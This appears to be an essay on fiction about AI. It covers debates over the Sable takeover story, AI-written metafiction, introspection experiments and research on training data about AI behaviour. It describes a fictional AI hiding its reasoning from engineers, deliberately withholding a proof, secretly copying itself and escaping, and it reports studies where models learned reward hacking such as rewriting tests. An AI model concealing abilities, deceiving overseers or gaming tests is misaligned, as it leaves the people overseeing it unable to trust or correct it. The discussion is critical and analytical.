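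*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, objects that the book offers parables in place of evidence and gives one of its three parts entirely to a fictional AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that Sable isn't evidence, which answers some of the criticism. The rest concerns the book's other two parts.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* firmly predicts only how the story ends. It compares this to a chess game against Stockfish, in which nobody can predict the program's moves but "that you will lose is, ultimately, an easy call" (quoted in SuperSummary). The call is easy in chess because people have lost to such programs countless times under fixed rules. No such record exists for a contest between humanity and a superintelligence.

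### The version that thinks in words

AI in Context, a YouTube channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, retold the story in a 40-minute video hosted by Aric Floyd. The channel kept the outline but made the machine more like current language models.

| | The book | The video |
|---|---|---|
| What Sable reasons in | Vectors | Tokens, which are words or pieces of words |
| How it uses many processors | As one mind | As many separate copies |
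| How it changes itself | By influencing the company's later training | By retraining itself directly |

They made these changes partly for simplicity and partly to show that the danger might require only a more capable version of existing technology, not a major new design.

A Sable that thinks in words is much easier to narrate. The book has to paraphrase every thought, but a film can show a machine's reasoning as the machine wrote it. The lightning gods also become less necessary. However, Galvanic's engineers could read those words too, so a scheming Sable would have to hide its intentions from them.

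Splitting Sable into copies also creates a problem, because separate copies need a reason to cooperate and a single mind does not. AI in Context quotes the book's image of 200,000 brains that share memories and what they learn, as opposed to 200,000 people talking. But even the book's version has this problem once customers have installed Sable all over the world. The probes in *Universal Paperclips* did not stay loyal to one plan, and Collier asked in an online discussion why every copy of Sable should do so through an entire takeover.

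Words don't reveal a final goal either. When AI in Context announced the video on the Effective Altruism Forum, one viewer praised the production but thought Sable's motives were never made clear near the end, and added that if the point was that nobody could know them, the video should have said so. The book's readers have already read about Mink and had several chapters on odd goals by the time they reach Sable. Someone who sees only the story encounters the unknown goal without that background.

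### A convenient breakthrough

Alexander liked much of the book but not this part of it. He had worked on *AI 2027*, another scenario of AI takeover, because he thought it avoided sounding like bad science fiction. He wants such stories to seem "eerily normal," closer to *The Martian* than to *Star Wars*, and finds Sable's "unnecessarily dramatic." He lists the deadline of 16 hours, the secret copies, the stolen cryptocurrency and the people in love with their chatbots, and says that each twist gives readers another chance to decide that the whole thing is crazy. (He also calls the company DeepAI instead of Galvanic.)

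Alexander's more serious complaint is that parallel scaling, the technique that makes Sable smarter the more processors it runs on, is a deus ex machina. Moderates like him expect many competing AIs to improve over years, which would give people time to catch the early failures. Yudkowsky and Soares expect one AI to go from safe to dangerous too fast for that, and they have invented a technology that makes it happen. He argues that they should defend this technology at length if they think it is likely, and that otherwise it just unfairly favors their side.

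Raemon replied that this was about as little science fiction as a story could contain and still have a superintelligence do anything. In Raemon's view, the takeover uses only technologies that already exist in some form, and the jump in Sable's ability is roughly what current trends would predict. Max Harms, who wrote *Crystal Society*, answered Collier's similar doubts in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He compared the new technique to earlier surprises, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and the discovery that models do better when they reason step by step. He also said that the argument doesn't depend on the new technique.

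These replies show that sudden advances happen, but not that this one will. 80,000 Hours lists OpenAI's o1 results among its sources as a real case in which a single run brought huge progress. The video also gives Harms some support, since its makers dropped the single parallel mind and still had a story, but this shows only that the plot can do without the invention. Alexander was asking how likely the plot is, and a sudden jump that nobody notices may greatly affect that likelihood.

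Collier pressed the same point in her reply to Harms. She withdrew her claim that the story needs an "intelligence explosion," in which an AI rapidly and repeatedly improves itself, after Harms pointed out that Sable does this only once it controls the planet. But she thought the story still needed a "pretty radical discontinuity," because Sable more or less wakes up overnight with a new ability and desire to escape. Others objected that the book mentions earlier models with similar thoughts, and that Sable is only the first clever enough to act on them. Both descriptions fit the plot. Whether the night counts as a break or as one more step depends on how much people could have learned from the earlier models, which is unclear from the story.

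Telling the story from the machine's side may have encouraged the sudden version. Harms quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares say they could have written about thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for the same calculated day. That story would be hard to tell from inside because it has no main character and no single night when everything changes. The slow version, which ends on an ordinary day, would be even harder. One AI with a deadline and a secret gives readers a character to follow, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they wanted a story that was easy to write. Their choice needn't reflect which future they find most likely, but readers will probably remember the version in which the AI escapes.

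Obstacles cause a similar difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares explain on the book's website that they made Galvanic fairly careful to give Sable a challenge. The challenge creates suspense, as in any story about a prison break, and readers may even hope that the plan works. Yet the book's thesis is that people would pose no real challenge to a superintelligence. Alexander suspects that the book is still answering critics from about 2005, who insisted that nobody would be foolish enough to give an AI access to the internet. He expects companies to give AIs such access willingly, but Sable has to get it through ingenuity.

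### Jealous chatbots and alien minds

Collier's other main objection is about motives. She argues that AIs trained on human writing take in human values and ways of thinking, and that when they have acted against people's interests so far, "the motives haven't exactly been alien." Chatbots flatter their users, for example, because flattery keeps people engaged, which makes money. The book's own example of a strange AI is Sydney, the personality of an early Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier likens Sydney to a jealous ex-girlfriend and adds that developers have since made such outbursts rare.

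Harms asked whether she really thought she knew Sydney's motives. Sydney produced the words of a jealous person, but that doesn't show that it wanted the journalist's love. Harms also wasn't sure it made sense to call Sydney an agent at all.

He has a point, and it applies to the flattery too. Profit is a clear reason for a company to train or sell a flattering chatbot, but the chatbot itself may have no reason, or one that nobody has thought of. The women who watched Heider and Simmel's triangles also saw clear motives in them.

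But Harms's reply also creates a problem for the book. If familiar behavior can hide an alien motive, it can't count against the claim that AI minds are alien, and it is hard to say what would. Strange behavior doesn't settle the matter either, since a faulty spelling checker behaves strangely without having alien purposes. Collier's examples are best taken as modest evidence about how current systems behave. They show that one can describe many AI failures without assuming a mind like Sable's, which readers may forget after spending three chapters inside that mind.

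### The proof that Sable kept to itself

In the morning, Galvanic's engineers find that Sable has solved a few of the problems but not the Riemann hypothesis. The narrators tell readers, "It could solve it," which the engineers don't know. Sable held back because a proof would bring it more attention than it wanted.

Kraus doubts that the rest of the story fits with this ability. An AI that can settle perhaps the most important open question in mathematics arrives in a world with no meaningful AI regulation. Its makers do no serious safety testing, hundreds of companies install it uncritically, and nobody suspects an AI during years of plague. He finds these assumptions unrealistic even for 2025, and much more so for a future with machines like Sable. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* responds to the general worry, beginning "We can hope so." It argues that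 extra time would help only if people used it to change course, and that even a huge security effort probably wouldn't do much against an adversary smarter than any human.

The Riemann hypothesis has been proved. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The newsletter Understanding AI reported it that month in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem." The day after the release, following several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

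A real AI helped to find the kind of proof that Sable withheld, and Alpöge published it. That doesn't show the book was wrong, because Yudkowsky and Soares never predicted that a capable AI would hide this particular proof, and they disowned the details of the plot in advance. The circumstances also differed. Alpöge guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, according to his account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). Sable spent the night unsupervised and could choose which problems to solve. Even an AI with secret plans might publish a proof if it expected fame to bring it more customers and more computers.

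The proof doesn't support the story either. Sable combines mathematical skill with long-range planning and a wish to be free, and Collier, in her exchange with Harms, questioned whether these have to develop together. If a system could be superb at mathematics without the other two, its success would be no more evidence of a takeover than Stockfish's success at chess.

Claude's proof shows at most that one system didn't conceal one ability on one occasion. A failure to prove the hypothesis would have shown even less. Until that November, every AI that had tried and failed had produced no proof, just like Sable, and the obvious explanation was that it couldn't. Only a narrator with access to the machine's thoughts can write "It could solve it." Galvanic's engineers could see only a few modest theorems, which delighted them, and a problem that remained unsolved.

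## Stories that language models write about themselves

In March 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked an unreleased language model for "a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief." (Metafiction is fiction that draws attention to its own making.) The model produced a story narrated by an AI, and Altman posted it on X, writing that nothing by an AI had really struck him before. The Guardian published the story a day later as "A Machine-Shaped Hand." According to the AI company Scale, it drew more than six million views on X within a week.

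The narrator is an AI told to write about grief. It invents a woman called Mila, who has lost a man called Kai and feeds the AI his texts and emails so it can answer in his voice. They talk for months, then her visits become rarer and stop. Throughout, the narrator reminds readers that Mila and Kai don't exist and that it can't miss anyone.

### The kitchen it doesn't have

In one story, the narrator suggests a kitchen untouched since winter, a cracked mug and the smell of something burnt, then says, "I don't have a kitchen, or a sense of smell." It adds that a technician once compared the server room's smell to coffee spilled on electronics. The narratologist Gerald Prince called such passages "the disnarrated," meaning things a story mentions only to say that they didn't happen. They affect readers much as ordinary description does, because readers have to picture the mug to understand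 that it is missing.

Feelings get into the story in the same way. When Mila asks whether it gets better, the narrator answers, "It becomes part of your skin," then explains that it felt nothing and was only repeating what a hundred thousand voices agreed on. But it keeps adding "maybe" and "perhaps," as people do when examining themselves. It also resents the engineers who trimmed its vocabulary: "They don't tell you what they take." Near the end it denies feeling loss but still claims grief, which it describes as "not that I feel loss, but that I can never keep it."

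In *Malak*, an outside narrator tells readers that the drone felt no thrill. In this story, the machine itself denies having an inner life, and to do so in the first person it has to look inward and report finding nothing. The story is therefore full of introspection, most of it about the narrator's lack of an inner life.

The narrator's account of its memory is also inconsistent. It says it once knew that selenium "tastes of rubber bands," until an update removed the connection. But if the update had removed that connection, the narrator couldn't describe it.

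### "Too much meta and too little fiction"

The novelist Jeanette Winterson (2025), in *A writer's viewpoint OpenAI's short story is beautiful*, prefers to call AI "alternative intelligence" and thinks its capacity to be "other" is what the human race needs. Ingram, in *Can OpenAI do creative writing?*, quotes her view that machines cannot feel but can be "taught what feeling feels like." Winterson found beauty in the story's "understanding of its lack of understanding." The narrator mentions this lack often, but its trouble with the selenium suggests that it understands the lack less well than she thought.

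Max Norman was much harsher in The Drift's *Close reading ChatGPT's "metafiction"*. He points out that the paragraph in which the narrator says pronouns were never meant for it begins with "I." He thinks anyone who describes Thursday as a day "that tastes of almost-Friday" should be sentenced to community service. His main objection is that readers can't care about the narrator's grief because the model can't. This is an objection to the author rather than the narrator, since Robinson could care about an invented ship that doubted its own consciousness.

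The narratologist Stefan Iversen discussed the story with his colleague James Phelan on the podcast Project Narrative. Iversen divides the story into three levels: Mila and Kai at the bottom, then the "I" who addresses a "you," then whoever gave the "I" its instructions. The "you" has a heart and carries griefs, which makes the machine seem emptier. Iversen thinks the story does a fairly decent job of imagining a voice that has all the words in the world but no existence.

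But Phelan also finds "too much meta and too little fiction." Mila is hardly more than a name and a green sweater, so readers lose nothing when they learn that she is made up. Late in the story, the narrator announces as a twist that someone had typed a prompt, but it already revealed this in its first sentence. Phelan adds that a narrator whose memory gets wiped could hardly describe months with Mila.

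Iversen's favorite phrase was the narrator's description of itself as "a democracy of ghosts," which he then learned comes from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pnin*. Norman calls this uncredited borrowing perhaps the only interesting metafictional moment in the piece.

Both Iversen and Dini (2025), in *Literature Is Not a Vibe*, think the more important story is the one OpenAI was telling about its product. Iversen notes that the company was raising money that month. Rachele Dini, a literary scholar then facing redundancy, calls the text "a clever piece of propaganda." Science fiction writers have long used the exploited robot to win sympathy for exploited people. In her view, this robot wins sympathy for a software company's product and draws attention away from the writers whose work trained it.

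### Does a real machine make it more authentic?

The narrator lists its instructions at the start, ending with "above all, be original." Altman's prompt didn't ask for originality. On Project Narrative, Iversen takes the extra instruction as a sign of hidden prompting by OpenAI, while Phelan wonders if it follows from being asked for something literary. The model may also have invented it, because a narrator that complains about its instructions would plausibly list an extra one, and the text alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

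Nobody would ask the question about a human-written story, in which the machine's instructions are whatever the author says they are. A machine author makes the narration easier to check, though no more accurate. When a language model writes "I," readers can take the word to mean the system that produced it, and can then check some of the sentences. The narrator is right that it has no kitchen, and a model without a separate memory feature does lose a conversation when it ends. But the narrator also says that it "idled" between Mila's visits. A language model computes only when it has text to process, so no part of it would have been waiting for Mila.

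A language model that narrates a story as an AI could presumably also have narrated one as a widow or a lighthouse, and nobody would treat the lighthouse story as evidence about lighthouses, however fluent it was. Treating the model's fluent narration as evidence about AIs requires the same caution, especially since the model had many earlier fictional AIs to learn from.

Scale gave Altman's prompt to more than a dozen models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a narrator that keeps a log and reports that a picture of a dead woman's smile took 0.03 seconds longer than usual to sharpen. The narrator writes a tender sentence about a grieving character called Anya, rewrites it in clinical jargon and comments, "Better. More precise. Less… human." A language model can write one version as easily as the other, and both come from its training. Gemini's narrator puts on a robot's manner, whereas Lem's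 Golem put on a human one for its audience.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a story about an AI that refuses to imitate a dead person's voice, even though it can. Scale's reviewer found all three stories emotionally flat and thought the OpenAI and Gemini ones were the strongest.

### More Thursdays

Dini gave the same prompt ten times to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then available to the public. It repeatedly wrote about AIs that try to stand in for dead people and disappoint the living. Language models narrated 80 percent of the stories. When she asked for something "REALLY DIFFERENT," it wrote about an AI whose user dies before the AI can finish a story about grief. Winterson had guessed that Altman chose metafiction to escape the formulas of genre fiction, but this model's metafiction evidently followed a formula too.

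Newer models write better, according to some people who test them. The fiction writer Bjartur, in *Experiments With Opus 4.6′s Fiction*, found a story by Claude Opus 4.6 significantly better than one by Sonnet 4.5, though he laughed at only one joke. *StoryScope* (2026), a study of features that separate human from AI fiction, reports that human stories tend to stay with a single focal character. It also reports that their narrators don't address the reader, which the narrator of "A Machine-Shaped Hand" does constantly.

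In 2026 a company called Hyperstition ran Unslop, a contest for fiction written by AI. The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* reproduces the opening of the winning story, whose narrator received a medal for preserving feeling and that night lay down and "ate the day." The story begins, "They gave me the medal on a Thursday," the same day of the week on which Mila lost Kai.

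In the Hacker News discussion *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, which the user networked opened, Gwern argued that many of the entries were secretly about being a chatbot, although the winner's opening never mentions a computer. One of his examples is "The Tallyman," about a creature that collects debts and must take exactly what it is owed. It speaks in a clerk's helpful voice and shows "something near regret" when it can't be merciful. Gwern reads this as a plea for giving AIs more autonomy. One reader replied that Senator McCarthy would have found communists in the same stories. Another agreed that the Tallyman stands for an AI but found no plea for autonomy.

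The third reader has a point, since any servant bound by rules can stand for a chatbot, including those invented before chatbots existed. One could test Gwern's idea by mixing the entries with human stories, removing the labels and asking readers to mark the AI allegories. If they marked the human stories just as often, the pattern would be evidence about readers in 2026 more than about the models.

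### A character assembled from text

*Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, offers one way to understand the narrator of such stories. It describes a chatbot as playing a character drawn from the many characters in its training text. The paper illustrates this with a guessing game in which the player asks yes-or-no questions about an object the model says it has thought of. A person playing honestly would have one object in mind from the start. The model names an object when the player gives up, but if the player regenerates that last answer, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

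The same test would work on Mila. If the model generated the story again, she might be called Anya, with a different dead man and different flowers, and the narrator would be just as sorry.

Chatbots are more consistent than this suggests, because companies train them further after they have learned to predict text. *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah of Anthropic, proposes that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that further training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. The paper leaves open how much of the model's behavior this character explains. The ship in *Aurora*, which learned to say "we" by reading novels, is a fairly good match for a model in the first stage.

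In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) measured what novels contribute to a language model's training. They trained two versions of BERT, a small model from 2018 that fills in missing words, on two billion words each. The first was trained only on Wikipedia, while a quarter of the second's text came from novels. The second was better at predicting words such as "she," "you," "know" and "want," even in Wikipedia articles. On novels that were in neither training set, it correctly predicted 66 percent of the hidden words, compared with 54 percent for the Wikipedia version.

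The two versions of BERT also wrote differently. The one trained on Wikipedia described a bird that builds a dummy nest and lays between 28 and 31 eggs. The one trained on novels produced dialogue in which someone interrupts to ask, "wait. our man died?" Roland and So conclude that the model learned from fiction the rules for writing a "somebody," a person who has beliefs and changes them. This shows that a program can learn from stories how to write about knowing and wanting, which is much of what a first-person narrator needs. It doesn't show that a chatbot gets its personality from novels, because BERT isn't a chatbot.

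In *Q&A with the author of Artificial Fiction*, the literary scholar David Rando says he would like machines to write something else. His 2026 book is a thought experiment in which he assumes that great machine fiction exists and asks what it would offer. He imagines new genres and new kinds of realism that don't put people at the center, rather than a machine *Middlemarch*. Human fiction would then look like one niche among others. He draws on animal studies, where scholars also ask how to value a creature without first making it resemble us.

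Machine fiction could change how readers see the world even if it doesn't accurately report anything inside its author. That is a better reason to want it than the hope that it will reveal a machine's inner life. But "A Machine-Shaped Hand" isn't the fiction Rando has in mind. Its narrator describes itself almost entirely by listing the human things it lacks, and little would push a model trained on human writing, for a company with human customers, to write differently. Getting a really nonhuman story from such a model would probably take a determined person, and the result would probably be hard to read.

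### Planting a thought

Even if a language model writes in a character's voice, its description of the machine might sometimes be accurate. Researchers can test this when they already know the correct answer. Jack Lindsey devised a way to know it in advance in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), a study for Anthropic.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was asked about one word, then subtracted the average for many other words. This left a pattern that stood for the concept behind that word. In separate conversations, he told the model that he might plant a thought in it, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything and what it noticed.

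In one trial he planted a pattern taken from text in capital letters, and the model reported noticing something related to loudness or shouting. It reported this before writing anything loud, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials at the best setting. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted concept. The model missed patterns that were too weak, and its answers became incoherent when the pattern was too strong.

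Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to storytelling. He put an irrelevant word, such as "bread," into the model's own reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to its activations from before the reply, it more often said it had meant the word, and gave a made-up reason. It seems to have used something internal to judge whether the word was its own. Lindsey doesn't treat any of this as evidence that the model has experiences.

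Later researchers got very different rates from other models. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), Joshua Fonseca Rivera trained a much smaller model to report planted concepts, then tested it on concepts it had not been trained on. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked a Qwen model about a concept they had planted earlier in the conversation, with and without first explaining how a model might detect one.

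| Study | Model | Planted concepts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20% | None in 100 trials |
| Rivera | Small model before training | 0.4% | 6.7% |
| Rivera | Same model after training | 85% | 0% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen, no explanation | 0.3% | Baseline |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen, with explanation | 39.2% | 0.6 points above baseline |

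The rates aren't directly comparable, because Lindsey and Rivera required the model to name the concept, while the Qwen figures measure only whether it noticed that something was there. Without the explanation, the Qwen model almost always denied that anything had happened, even though its middle layers carried a clear signal that something had. The signal faded before reaching the answer. A narrator that says "I felt nothing" may therefore be as unreliable as one that says it is heartbroken.

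In *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (2026), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald report another weakness. The open models they tested could sometimes tell that something was wrong but not what, and then tended to guess a common, concrete word such as "apple." People who sense that something is wrong but can't say what also guess at a likely explanation.

All these experiments test access to a concept. If researchers planted a pattern for sadness and the model correctly identified it, that would show that the model had detected the pattern, not that it was sad. A model's written account may also cover less of what it does than it used to. The UK AI Security Institute reported in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

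### Five thousand friendly novels

The model in Gwern's Clippy story reads one web page about an evil AI and takes over the world the same day. Real experiments have tested whether stories about AI change a model's behavior. They used many documents and found shifts in the model's tendencies.

In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic wrote two sets of fictional documents, one in which Claude often cheats to get a high score and one in which it never does. The documents discussed cheating without showing how to do it. Models trained on the first set became more inclined to cheat. Further training like that used for commercial chatbots removed the worst cheating, such as rewriting the tests meant to check the model's code, but some subtler effects remained.

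In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying the text about AI in their training data. They then asked the models what an AI should do in a range of situations. The model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned option 45 percent of the time. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised this to about 51 percent, and adding documents about well-behaved ones lowered it to 9 percent. Later chatbot training reduced the differences but did not eliminate them.

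The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, perhaps because ordinary web text already has plenty of bad AIs. These models were small by current standards, and choosing an answer about an AI in a described situation is easier than behaving well in a real one. A model might have learned which answer the AI in such a question is supposed to pick. Still, there is now some direct evidence for the idea that Alexander Turner called "pretty hypothetical".

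Hyperstition, the company behind the Unslop contest, has already acted on the idea. rhorst reports in *Machining Friction* that the company has released five thousand full-length novels for use in training. In all of them, the AI is a friendly companion who doesn't turn evil late in the story. The novels are apparently not very gripping. If Gwern is right about the contest entries, they could complicate the plan, because future models may also train on stories in which a rule-bound servant longs for more freedom.

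### Carrying the one

There can be good grounds for describing a chatbot's character in human terms, so doing so needn't be anthropomorphism. If training has produced an assistant that reliably apologizes and changes the subject when a user is upset, "tactful" fairly describes its behavior and helps predict what it will do next. A story that gave this assistant a tactful narrator would portray that behavior accurately, though the narrator could still be wrong about what causes it.

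*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the rough size of the answer, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model replied that it had added the 6 and the 9, carried the one and then added the tens, as schoolbooks teach. A helpful person would give the same explanation, and it would be useful to a child, but it didn't describe the steps the model had used.

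Accounts of training in a model's voice have the same problem on a larger scale. *Claudobiography*, a piece on LessWrong, describes noise burning away until "justice" becomes distinguishable from "revenge." Training changes a model's weights but leaves it no record of the changes, so a narrator who describes the process from inside must get the details elsewhere, most likely from what people have written about training.

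"A democracy of ghosts" is a more modest and almost technical-sounding claim. The model learned to console Mila from the writing of many people, most of whom never knew it was being used. But they don't vote on its answers or influence them equally. After the model had learned from their writing, OpenAI trained it further and chose which kinds of answer to reward.
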